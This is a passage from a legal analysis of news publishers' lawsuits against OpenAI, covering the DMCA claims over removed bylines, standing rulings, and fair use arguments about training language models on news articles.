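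The last element separates harmless editing from misconduct. In *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.*, Manhattan judge Rakoff (2025) gives the example of a reader who deletes such information from a downloaded article to make it easier to read. He contrasts this reader with a copywriting service that strips it from other publications' articles and passes them off to clients as its own work. Both remove the information on purpose, but the service is much more likely to cause further infringement.

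A separate paragraph, section 1202(b)(3), forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed the information without authority. It has the same requirement about infringement. The distributor need not have removed the information itself, but the publisher has to prove distribution.

### What an extractor keeps from a news page

Suppose the Free Press's water main article had a headline and byline at the top and a copyright notice at the bottom. The table shows what would happen to each part if Dragnet and Newspaper, the extractors OpenAI used for WebText, worked as The Intercept describes.

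| On the web page | Copyright management information? | Dragnet | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu: "News, Sports, Weather" | No | Discards | Discards |
| Headline: "Burst main floods Maple Street" | Yes | Discards | Can save |
| "By Ellen Marsh" | Yes | Discards | Can save |
| "By the time the city found the valve, Maple Street had flooded..." | No | Keeps | Keeps |
| "© 2017 Detroit Free Press" | Yes | Discards | Discards |

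With Dragnet, the saved document would begin "By the time the city found the valve" and would not name the reporter or the copyright owner. With Newspaper, a developer could keep the title and author, but The Intercept alleged that OpenAI chose to leave them out so that the files would match Dragnet's.

The Intercept's data scientist also looked at a public recreation of C4, a dataset that Google made from Common Crawl, and found 2,753 of The Intercept's pages. None had a copyright notice or terms of use, and the vast majority had neither title nor author. OpenAI did not make C4, so this is only indirect evidence of what its own files contained.

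For the purposes of its summary judgment motion, OpenAI accepts that its scripts did not always capture this information. It says that a web page's raw file has thousands of lines of code, with the title and author scattered among hundreds or thousands of fields. A model trained on such files, it says, would mostly produce illegible code. Its scripts find the useful prose and keep it, and OpenAI says they do not search for bylines to delete.

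Whether this is intentional removal depends on what "intentionally" means. Someone who trims a print to fit a frame may know that this will cut off the artist's signature, even though that isn't the goal. OpenAI argues that section 1202(b) does not cover removal that is only a known side effect. It points out that a 1995 bill would have forbidden people to "knowingly" remove the information, but Congress enacted "intentionally" instead.

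The Second Circuit's 2026 decision in *McGucken v. Shutterstock* supports OpenAI. Shutterstock, an online image library, allegedly removed the metadata from every image that people uploaded. The court ruled in Shutterstock's favour because unrebutted evidence showed that the company mainly wanted to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information. In August 2026, a California judge dismissed a similar claim against Meta, reasoning that keeping useful information and discarding the rest does not prove intent.

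According to PayAuthors, the news plaintiffs reply that the extractors removed copyright management information by design. They can also distinguish the Shutterstock case, because Shutterstock's reasons had nothing to do with infringement, while OpenAI extracted text to prepare copies for training, the use the publishers call infringing. And if The Intercept is right about Newspaper, someone at OpenAI could have kept the titles and authors but chose not to. That is better evidence of intent than Dragnet's ordinary operation, although OpenAI can still say that it wanted uniform files and had no interest in hiding who wrote them.

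### How removal is supposed to lead to infringement

The publishers argue that extraction facilitated OpenAI's own infringement in training its models. OpenAI answers that training is fair use, so extraction facilitated nothing unlawful. A California judge accepted this reasoning in June 2025, in a case book authors brought against Meta. He thought it made no sense for Congress to protect fair users from infringement claims and then make them liable under the DMCA for removing "some boilerplate".

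If a court decides that training is not fair use, the publishers can quote OpenAI's brief, which calls text extraction "an essential step of the pretraining process". OpenAI could reply that losing the byline was incidental to that step, since a model can learn from an article with its byline attached.

The publishers also argue that removing bylines and copyright notices conceals infringement. Rakoff found it hard to see how removing a byline from an article in a private dataset could conceal anything. He was more receptive to the theory that if ChatGPT recites an article without its byline, a user may publish the text without realising who owns it, or with less fear of being caught. He found it plausible that OpenAI had reason to expect this. The Intercept's data scientist had obtained three partial recitations, and OpenAI had promised to cover commercial users' costs if copyright owners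 sued them, which suggested that it expected some users to infringe.

OpenAI now has evidence against this theory. Its expert examined the 68 alleged recitations that the parties' experts had found in users' conversations and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. But if a user posts the passage on a website, readers there may see neither the prompt nor the source.

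OpenAI also says that the publishers' experts ran no experiment to show that a model trained with bylines would recite them correctly. The omission matters because language models often attribute text to the wrong source. An expert could have tested this by training one small model on articles with their bylines and another on the same articles without them.

The publishers must also show that OpenAI had reason to expect infringement when it removed the information. OpenAI built WebText before Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2 had memorised news articles. Its knowledge should be easier to prove for datasets it built after May 2022, when it began studying recitation in Project Giraffe.

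### Raw Story's lawsuit and its revival

The news website Raw Story and its sister site AlterNet sued OpenAI on February 28, 2024, only over the alleged removal of copyright management information from their articles. Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) notes that they did not claim copyright infringement. They relied on public approximations of OpenAI's datasets, in which their articles seemed to appear without this information. They also argued that ChatGPT would have included the information in its answers if OpenAI had trained it on articles that still had it.

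OpenAI replied that the publishers lacked standing. A federal court can hear a claim only if the defendant caused the plaintiff a concrete injury that the court can remedy, and a violation of a statute is not enough by itself. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled on a class action by 8,185 people whose files at the credit agency TransUnion wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists or criminals. It decided that 6,332 of them had no standing to seek damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any business during the period at issue. The Court reasoned that an injury must resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised, and that an inaccurate file nobody else saw did not.

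Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed Raw Story's case on November 7, 2024. She found that a byline missing from an article in OpenAI's dataset caused no concrete injury unless ChatGPT had passed the article on without the byline. In her view, the publishers' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying. She ruled that they could seek neither damages nor an injunction, and denied them permission to amend their complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2024). Barry Sookman's *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI* (2024) describes this as the first time a court had dismissed such a claim for lack of standing.

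Two weeks later, Rakoff let The Intercept's very similar claim against OpenAI proceed. He explained in February 2025 that the DMCA had added a new right to copyright owners' existing property rights. He reasoned that the owner of a property right can suffer an injury even if nobody publishes the altered copy.

Raw Story then argued more narrowly that OpenAI had removed the information by making new copies of the articles, and that this injured the publishers in the same way as any other unauthorised copying. McMahon would not let the publishers amend their complaint. When the case moved to Judge Stein with the other OpenAI lawsuits, they asked him to reconsider, pointing out that he had found standing on the same issue in The New York Times's case. He refused in June 2025. Loeb & Loeb explain that the rule the publishers relied on allows relief from a final judgment only in "extraordinary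 circumstances".

The publishers appealed. *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reports that at the March 2026 hearing, one appeals judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer could not say whether the company's system had duplicated the articles while removing the information. The answer mattered because duplication would connect the removal to a traditional copyright injury.

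On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit vacated the dismissal and told the lower court to let the publishers amend their complaint, Raw Story (2026) reported. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the 2–1 majority that the publishers had plausibly alleged that the act of removing the information involved making unauthorised copies of their articles. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was enough for standing. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if the information had stayed attached.

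Jacobs has a point, because OpenAI would still have copied the Free Press article without permission if it had kept the byline. The majority found the injury in the copying, but the violation the publishers allege is the removal. The injury and the violation coincide if one act both copied the article and removed the byline, as when an extractor writes a new file without it. The decision would help a publisher less if someone had deleted the byline from a lawful copy. The majority left "for another day" whether removal alone is an injury.

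The court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI can ask the Second Circuit to rehear the case or ask the Supreme Court to take it.

### Judge Stein's rulings

Stein first ruled on the claim in spring 2025, in the cases brought by the Times, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. He let the Daily News and the center proceed with their removal claims against OpenAI but dismissed the Times's (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft*, 2025). He also dismissed all three removal claims against Microsoft and all the distribution claims. The publishers could amend their complaints, and in its September 2026 motion OpenAI treats removal as a claim that all five news plaintiffs are making.

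Stein went further on standing than the Second Circuit later did. He accepted lost subscriptions as an injury and also reasoned that removal could make users less worried that using ChatGPT might add to infringement. He rejected an argument similar to the one Jacobs made in dissent. *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Stein as saying that the possibility of the same harm without removal "misses the point".

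In December 2025, Stein allowed Ziff Davis to pursue both its removal claim and its distribution claim. The distribution claim survived partly because of the WebText sample that OpenAI had published on GitHub. Ziff Davis alleged that the sample contained the full text of hundreds of its articles without their copyright information, and that its licence let anyone copy and sell the data. Rakoff had dismissed The Intercept's distribution claim for lack of supporting facts. OpenAI also argued that some of the ChatGPT answers in Ziff Davis's exhibit contained copyright management information because they linked to the articles. Stein did not need to decide this, because the WebText copies had no links.

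In all these rulings, Stein assumed that the publishers' allegations were true. OpenAI is now asking him to reject the removal claims on the evidence, and he has not yet ruled on that request.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided a related case, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (Miller, 2026). The case concerns programmers who had published code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Their licences let others reuse the code, often on condition that each copy included the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, two coding tools trained on public code from the site, allegedly reproduced some of it nearly word for word without that information.

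The Ninth Circuit found that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But it ruled against them on the meaning of "remove or alter", holding that the tools create new works that never contained copyright management information, rather than taking it off an existing copy. The court declined to consider the programmers' argument that the companies had removed the information from the training inputs, because the programmers had forfeited it.

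The decision does not bind judges in New York, though they may find it persuasive. If Stein followed it, a publisher could not win a removal claim just by showing that ChatGPT had recited an article without its byline. The publisher could still sue over the extractor, because the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether using it counts as removal.

OpenAI may try to apply the same reasoning to the extractor, which also writes a new file that never contained the byline and leaves the newspaper's web page unchanged. The Second Circuit's decision could even help OpenAI, because the majority found standing on the basis that extraction involves making copies.

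The publishers have a good answer, because OpenAI's raw copy of the page contained the byline and the extracted file is a copy of the article on that page. A model's output is connected to the article much less directly, through the model's parameters. If copying everything except the byline did not count as removal, people could avoid section 1202(b) by pasting the body of an article into a new document.

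### The stronger version of USA TODAY Co.'s claim

USA TODAY Co. has a stronger claim over the training data than over ChatGPT's answers. The Second Circuit's decision binds the Manhattan court and closely fits text extraction. The publishers should have little trouble showing standing, since they are also suing over the copying itself. Their lawyers, Rothwell Figg, brought a removal claim in the Daily News case that survived a motion to dismiss.

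The publishers also do not need to know exactly what OpenAI's files contain before they sue. The Seattle Times alleges deliberate removal "upon information and belief". Rakoff allowed The Intercept to rely partly on such allegations because OpenAI had kept the contents of its newer datasets secret, but he also relied on The Intercept's detailed account of the extractors. He dismissed the claim against Microsoft because it lacked similar detail.

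The GPT-5.6 answers in the complaint's exhibit are a weaker basis for the claim. They seem to come from retrieval, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI removed from its training data. If an answer links to the newspaper's article, OpenAI can argue that the link is copyright management information. The publishers can try to distinguish *Doe v. GitHub* on the ground that ChatGPT fetches a page with a byline before it writes the answer. But they would need an answer that copied the article and left out both the byline and the link.

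To prove the training claim, the publishers must show that their articles had bylines or copyright notices when OpenAI collected them, and that OpenAI's copies did not. They can use archived pages to show the first. For the second, they could compare those pages with any of their articles in the public WebText sample, but for later datasets they will need OpenAI's files and source code. They must also prove that OpenAI removed the bylines or notices intentionally and had reason to know the removal would help cause or conceal infringement.

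The best public evidence of removal is also the oldest, and copyright law's three-year time limit may bar claims that old. In the Ziff Davis case, OpenAI argued that claims based on WebText came too late, but Stein refused to consider the argument because OpenAI had raised it only in a reply brief. OpenAI can raise it earlier in the USA TODAY Co. case.

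## Whether training on articles is fair use

OpenAI's main defence of its training data is that pretraining on the articles was fair use. If a court agrees, the publishers lose their infringement claim over WebText, WebText2 and Common Crawl, and their DMCA claim over the same files becomes much weaker. They keep their claims over retrieval and ChatGPT's answers. Judge Stein has not yet ruled on the defence in the earlier newspaper cases, and courts elsewhere have reached different results on AI training.

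### Three earlier rulings

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training language models is fair use in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided first, on June 23, three authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over its collection of books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup found that training was transformative and fair, and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought because this only changed their format. But he did not excuse the permanent library it had built from pirated copies. Anthropic then settled with the authors, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

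Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. He too found the training highly transformative, and he ruled for Meta against 13 authors. But he said that they had made the wrong arguments, and that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because it could harm the market for those works. The authors had offered almost no evidence of that harm.

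The AI company lost the third case. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a court opinion, and link each to the relevant passage.

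According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), ROSS trained its software on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the contractor labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor took thousands of the questions from headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software learned to match questions with passages. The trial court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed that the headnotes were protected and that ROSS's use was not fair.

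The table shows which side each factor favoured. The *ROSS* column gives the trial judge's 2025 findings. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* discusses each one.

| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | ROSS |
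| Amount used | Anthropic | Meta | ROSS |
| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |

In all three cases, the side that won on purpose and market effect won on fair use.

None of these decisions binds Stein, who has to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. *ROSS* carries more weight than the California rulings because it comes from an appeals court, but it concerned a non-generative AI tool that only returned passages from existing court opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit emphasized this difference, but that copyright lawyers expect the parties in generative AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

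Interest groups already disagree about how far the decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the rights holders' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The merger objection has little bearing on newspapers, because a headnote restates one legal rule, often in the court's own words, while two reporters at the same council meeting would write quite different articles.

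### How a newspaper's case compares

OpenAI can distinguish *ROSS* fairly easily. ROSS copied from one rival to build a substitute for that rival's product, Westlaw. Its advertisements compared it with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. OpenAI collected text from millions of websites to build a product that most people use for purposes other than news.

Some comparisons with the ROSS case help the publishers. Thomson Reuters used its headnotes to train its own AI search tool, and USA TODAY Co. put an AI answer tool called DeeperDive on its website in 2025, so each company uses its own material in the kind of product sold by the company it sued. ROSS lost even though its tool showed users only court opinions, which anyone may copy, whereas ChatGPT has sometimes shown users the newspapers' own sentences.

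Those sentences also distinguish the newspapers from the book authors who lost in California. The *Bartz* authors did not claim Claude had given users infringing text, and Alsup said their case would have been different if it had. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert could not get its Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. The news plaintiffs have examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles, though OpenAI's figures suggest this is very rare.

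On the other hand, newspapers can't point to the use of pirated copies, which hurt Anthropic most. The Decoder's *Copyright pressure mounts as OpenAI battles over newspapers and pirate libraries* reports that an employee downloaded OpenAI's book collections from the pirate library LibGen in 2018 and that OpenAI later renamed them Books1 and Books2. That helps the authors suing OpenAI but does little for USA TODAY Co., whose articles OpenAI allegedly took from the company's websites and from Common Crawl. The nearest equivalent for newspapers is the accusation that OpenAI bypassed paywalls, which OpenAI denies.

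### Whether pretraining has a new purpose

The first factor depends largely on how a judge describes what OpenAI did with an article. OpenAI's description focuses on the training process. The Free Press published its water main article to tell people about a burst pipe, while OpenAI used the same text to train a model, and nobody read the article during training. The finished model can translate a letter or fix a computer program, which no newspaper does. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues in a brief quoted by Rijo that training is "among the most clearly transformative uses" any court has had to assess. The Second Circuit's Google Books decision supports this argument because it allowed Google to copy whole books to build a search tool that served a different purpose from reading them.

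The news plaintiffs focus on the product that the training makes possible. According to PayAuthors, they argue, as they do about retrieval, that the copying shares the articles' purpose of delivering news. They again rely on the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, under which the first fair use factor is likely to weigh against a commercial use whose purpose is the same as, or highly similar to, the original's, unless the copier has some other justification.

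According to PayAuthors, OpenAI answers that the publishers are confusing pretraining with browsing. This is convincing for this morning's news but less so for old news. If someone asks about Detroit's 2013 bankruptcy, the model can answer without searching the web, partly because it trained on newspaper accounts of it. Newspapers sell access to the same kind of information in their archives. But an answer that gives only dates, sums and names contains nothing that copyright protects.

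*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) interprets *ROSS* as giving less weight to the fact that a model sat between the copying and the product than to what the model was for. Even if Stein takes that approach, he will have to decide what ChatGPT is for. ROSS's product had a single function, which it shared with Westlaw, while people can use ChatGPT for recipes, cover letters and explanations of a city budget. Chhabria relied on a similar range of functions in Meta's model when he found that Meta's use of books had a different purpose from the books themselves. The publishers can reply that a product with a billion users may compete seriously with newspapers even if only a small fraction of its use concerns news.

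The commercial value of the models counts against OpenAI, though many commercial uses are fair. *Seattle Times v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says that page visits to Microsoft's search engine Bing rose by more than 15 percent in the six weeks after Microsoft added OpenAI's technology in February 2023. The increase suggests that people wanted the new feature, but it is poor evidence of the value of pretraining on news because Bing's chatbot also searched the web.

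In April 2026 the Third Circuit also found that UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, had made a transformative use of copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought the decision might help AI companies win but warned that the precedent may be hard for them to apply. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* notes that Judge Restrepo, who also sat on the *ROSS* panel, wrote the opinion. The two decisions are easy to reconcile because governments had adopted the standards as law and UpCodes was telling people what the law required, while ROSS was building a rival to Westlaw. Pretraining is not very similar to either use.

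If Stein considers pretraining on its own, OpenAI will probably win the first factor. The publishers' chances improve the more he treats training, retrieval and ChatGPT's answers as parts of one news product.

### Whether OpenAI needed the articles

Under *Warhol*, courts also consider why the copier had to take this particular material. A parody has to borrow from the work it mocks so that people recognize the target. A language model does not comment on the Free Press article, so OpenAI has to justify the copying by arguing that it needed a huge and varied collection of text and could not get one any other way.

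According to PayAuthors, the news plaintiffs reply that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news content to generalise, which means to handle text unlike anything they trained on. If the experts did concede this, the admission helps the plaintiffs, but one could say the same of recipe sites, court opinions or any other single category of text. Removing any one category would barely change the model, even though removing all of them would leave nothing to train on. USA TODAY's articles probably made up less than a tenth of a percent of GPT-3's training data, so OpenAI could have managed without them. Google could also have managed without any one book, but it had a better reason to want every book, because a search tool cannot find anything in a book it lacks.

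The complaint's quotation from the House of Lords bears on this argument. PayAuthors describes it as Altman's statement, and Daily News (2026) said in an earlier complaint that Altman "conceded in testimony" that OpenAI could not make commercially viable products without copyrighted material. The passage that follows in that complaint comes from OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated December 5, 2023, which the company sent to a Lords committee studying large language models. The document is written on OpenAI's behalf throughout and does not mention Altman, so it seems mistaken to attribute the passage to him or call it testimony. The mistake should matter little in court, because a plaintiff can generally use a company's written statements against it, whoever signed them.

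The committee had asked OpenAI for its position on copyrighted works in training data and what options existed for building models without them. OpenAI replied that copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression", including forum posts and scraps of computer code, so training leading models without copyrighted materials would be impossible. It added that training a model only on public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

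The publishers object to OpenAI's use of unlicensed material, but the sentence refers to copyrighted material in general, which would include any articles OpenAI had paid to use. In the same submission, OpenAI says that it licenses some of its training data, mentions a deal with the Associated Press and maintains that copyright law does not forbid training, but it never says that it needs newspapers.

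Later research fits this narrow reading. In 2025 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, each with 7 billion parameters, on public domain and openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. The result does not contradict OpenAI, because the models were far behind the leading models of the time and much openly licensed text is still under copyright. But it shows that a developer can build a useful model without using text whose owners never gave permission.

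If no one can build a general model from a small collection of text, that helps OpenAI show that copying a large one was reasonable for its purpose. But necessity alone does not excuse the copying. A film studio that cannot make its film without a novelist's plot still has to buy the rights. Daily News makes the same point in its complaint, which lists content alongside the electricity, programmers and buildings that OpenAI pays for.

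Each side has to be careful because it makes two claims that can seem inconsistent. The publishers say that OpenAI needed high-quality writing and also that it did not need news. They can hold both positions by arguing that OpenAI needed good prose but could have got it lawfully, for example by buying it. OpenAI says that it needed copyrighted text in bulk and also that no one publisher's articles made much difference. Both statements are probably true, but a judge might then wonder why OpenAI could not leave out the publishers who would object.

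### Factual writing and whole articles

The second factor helps OpenAI more than it helped the companies in the California cases. Alsup and Chhabria both found that it favoured the authors, because their books were highly expressive. News reports are mainly factual, and the ones at issue were already published. OpenAI can also argue that a model learns facts and ordinary patterns of English from an article, which reporters don't own.

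The publishers' best answer comes from the Google Books decision, which OpenAI relies on elsewhere. In that case, the Second Circuit said that news reports are factual works but that others are still not free to copy them, and it gave the second factor almost no weight. The publishers can also point out that OpenAI could have obtained bare facts from databases. It wanted well-written text and chose sources for GPT-3 partly for their quality, so a column by an Arizona Republic writer is worth more to it as an example of prose than as a record of events.

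On the third factor, the publishers argue that OpenAI copied entire articles. OpenAI replies that courts ask whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose. A model trained on only the first half of each article would learn little about how articles end. Both California judges accepted this kind of reasoning for books. The Google Books court also gave more weight to how much text reached the public than to how much Google had copied internally, so it is relevant here too that OpenAI's models rarely recite articles.

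OpenAI's argument justifies copying whole articles better than copying so many of them. It had to use complete documents to teach the model how documents work, but it did not obviously have to use every available document from a given newspaper. But judges' findings on the third fair use factor, the amount copied, usually follow their findings on the first, the purpose of the use. If pretraining has a legitimate new purpose, copying whole articles is unlikely to defeat the defence.

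### Market dilution

*Kadrey* sorted market harm from AI training into three kinds. A model might reproduce the works, so that people read its copies instead. It might deprive owners of fees for training licences. Or it might cause market dilution by helping users produce so many competing works that the originals lose sales, even if none of the new works copies anything.

Recitation is too rare to do much damage by itself. The judges disagreed about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria held that they do not, while the trial judge in *ROSS* held that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

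Chhabria thought dilution was the authors' strongest potential argument. He gave the example of a model trained on copyrighted biographies, whose users then generate endless new ones. Robert Caro's famous book about Lyndon Johnson would probably keep selling, but less famous Johnson biographies might not, and fewer people would write them. Chhabria believed this harm could often defeat fair use, even when the training was highly transformative. But the authors had barely mentioned the theory and had no real evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta.

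Alsup had rejected the same theory two days earlier. He compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because a class of schoolchildren cannot write countless books in seconds.

The Copyright Office had already endorsed dilution in its May 2025 report on AI training. It found that training would often be transformative, but warned that AI systems' speed and scale created a serious risk of diluting the market for the kinds of works they trained on. The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory" but based its view on the statute's wording, which requires courts to consider "the effect of the use" on the potential market for a work or on its value, without limiting the kind of effect. The report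 is not binding, and the Office released it as a pre-publication version.

One serious argument against the market dilution theory is that copyright restricts copying, not competition. A newspaper that learned to write better headlines by studying a rival, and then took its readers, would owe the rival nothing. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit refused to count book sales lost because Google's snippets gave people the facts they needed. This suggests that the court considers what caused a lost sale as well as the loss itself. Neither the Second Circuit nor the Supreme Court has ruled on dilution by AI.

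The other argument is that ChatGPT would write almost exactly as well if OpenAI had left every USA TODAY article out of its training data, so users would produce just as much competing text. The publishers can reply with a 1994 Supreme Court decision about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", which directs courts to consider what would happen if the defendant's kind of conduct became widespread. A judge would then consider the combined effect of AI companies copying from every newspaper, which could be large. But the judge would still need to compare that effect with what would happen if the companies trained on other text, since those models might flood the market too.

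Dilution also works differently for news than for novels. A model can write a romance novel from its parameters alone, but to report on a burst water main in Detroit, it needs facts that someone has gathered. For its output to compete with the Free Press's original reporting, a user would have to supply those facts or let the model search the web. If it searched, much of the harm would come from retrieval rather than training.

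Some newspaper work is more exposed to competition from AI models. A model can write gardening advice, travel guides, explanations of tax rules and summaries of past events without new reporting. Given a box score or a police press release, it can produce a passable routine story. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than 1,200 unreliable sites filled with AI-written articles by May 2025. The count is evidence that people use models this way, but it does not measure how many readers or advertisers those sites took from newspapers, or establish whether OpenAI's models wrote the articles.

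A local chain may have a better dilution argument than a national paper, because more of its output is routine stories that are easy to imitate. To use it, USA TODAY Co. would need evidence for specific kinds of articles in specific places, such as a fall in traffic to high school sports pages after AI-written competitors appeared. It would also have to show that training on news improved the writing produced by the competitors' models.

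### Judge Stein's order on the dilution study

The authors suing OpenAI tried to supply the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. One of their experts, Tuhin Chakrabarty, co-wrote a paper called "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", and another, Michael Lasinski, submitted a supplemental report. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to strike the report and stop the authors from using the paper. The companies alleged that the authors' lawyers had funded the paper. The authors and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations.

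Stein granted the request on October 6, 2026, in a single paragraph. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) explains that he did so "without opposition", because the authors had told him four days earlier that they would no longer rely on the paper. He did not say whether its findings were sound or who had paid for it. He also did not rule on dilution as a legal theory or on any other evidence of market harm.

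The order covers only the class actions by book authors, so the news plaintiffs and USA TODAY Co. can still argue dilution. A study of the book market would have been little use to a newspaper anyway. The authors, however, lost what looked like direct evidence for the theory just before Stein considers fair use. If he rejects dilution in their cases because they have not proved it, newspapers could still try with better evidence. If he decides that copyright law does not recognise dilution as a harm, his reasoning would apply to newspapers too.

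### The Justice Department and the other outside briefs

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting OpenAI and Microsoft's fair use defence. It told Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad infringement liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. *Trump Admin Tells Court* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that the department also warned of harm to scientific progress and to America's lead in AI if courts restricted OpenAI's access to data. The Intercept's lawyer, Matt Topic, said the government's position would cause an "unprecedented, uncompensated transfer of IP rights" from news organisations to technology companies.

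Courts can consider the country's position in AI even though it is not one of the four factors, because the Supreme Court considered the public benefits of copying when it ruled for Google in 2021 over its use of Oracle's software code. The publishers can point to the Second Circuit's 2024 decision against the Internet Archive, which accepted that free digital books benefit readers but gave more weight to the harm to authors' incentive to write. A judge could reason the same way about local reporting, which readers also need and which costs money to produce.

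The five news plaintiffs replied on September 28 that the Justice Department's statement deserved "no weight at all". PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) lists their reasons. They say the department filed the statement days before the summary judgment motions, so it had not seen the parties' evidence, and that it did not engage with the Copyright Office's report. They also say the statement departed from a March 2026 White House framework that encouraged licensing, and that licence fees would be small next to what AI developers already spend.

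Their point about timing is a good one. The department could set out legal principles without the evidence, but fair use depends heavily on facts it could not know, such as how often ChatGPT recites articles and how retrieval affects newspapers' traffic. The disagreement with the Copyright Office also makes it harder to treat the statement as the government's settled view. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after its report came out, and she sued to keep her job.

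ROSS tried to use the Justice Department's statement in its appeal. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters told the Third Circuit the statement did not support ROSS's defence. ROSS lost later that month.

Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs in November, and they do not divide neatly into creators on one side and technology companies on the other. Hendrix lists the Copyright Alliance, the record industry's trade association, the Writers Guilds and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the plaintiffs' side. Technology trade groups support OpenAI and Microsoft, but so do the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, the American Library Association and Authors Alliance.

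OpenAI's supporters mostly argue that a model analyses works to learn from them and does not republish them. Rijo reports that several also argue against the market dilution theory, which suggests that they see it as a real threat to the defence. The plaintiffs' side describes the same training as unlicensed copying that produces competing products. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency formally take no side in their brief, but argue that licences for AI training are workable. Hendrix points out that this favours the plaintiffs because it weakens the claim that developers have no practical alternative to copying without permission.

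Some of the law professors' briefs also take no side. Hendrix puts Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman in this group, though OpenAI included Sag among the 20 filers it quoted in support of fair use. The two are consistent, because a scholar can think training is generally fair and still decline to say OpenAI should win on these facts.

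## How the Manhattan court handles the publishers' cases

Judge Stein is considering fair use on motions that don't involve USA TODAY Co. The five news plaintiffs' cases are part of *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, number 1:25-md-03143, a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles similar federal lawsuits until trial. USA TODAY Co. sued in the same court a month after the fair use motions were filed, so the timetable of the older cases will probably determine how quickly its own case proceeds.

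### From transfer to trial

Congress created multidistrict litigation in 1968 for lawsuits in different federal districts that share questions of fact. A panel of seven judges decides whether to bring the cases together and which judge should handle them. The panel does not need the parties' consent.

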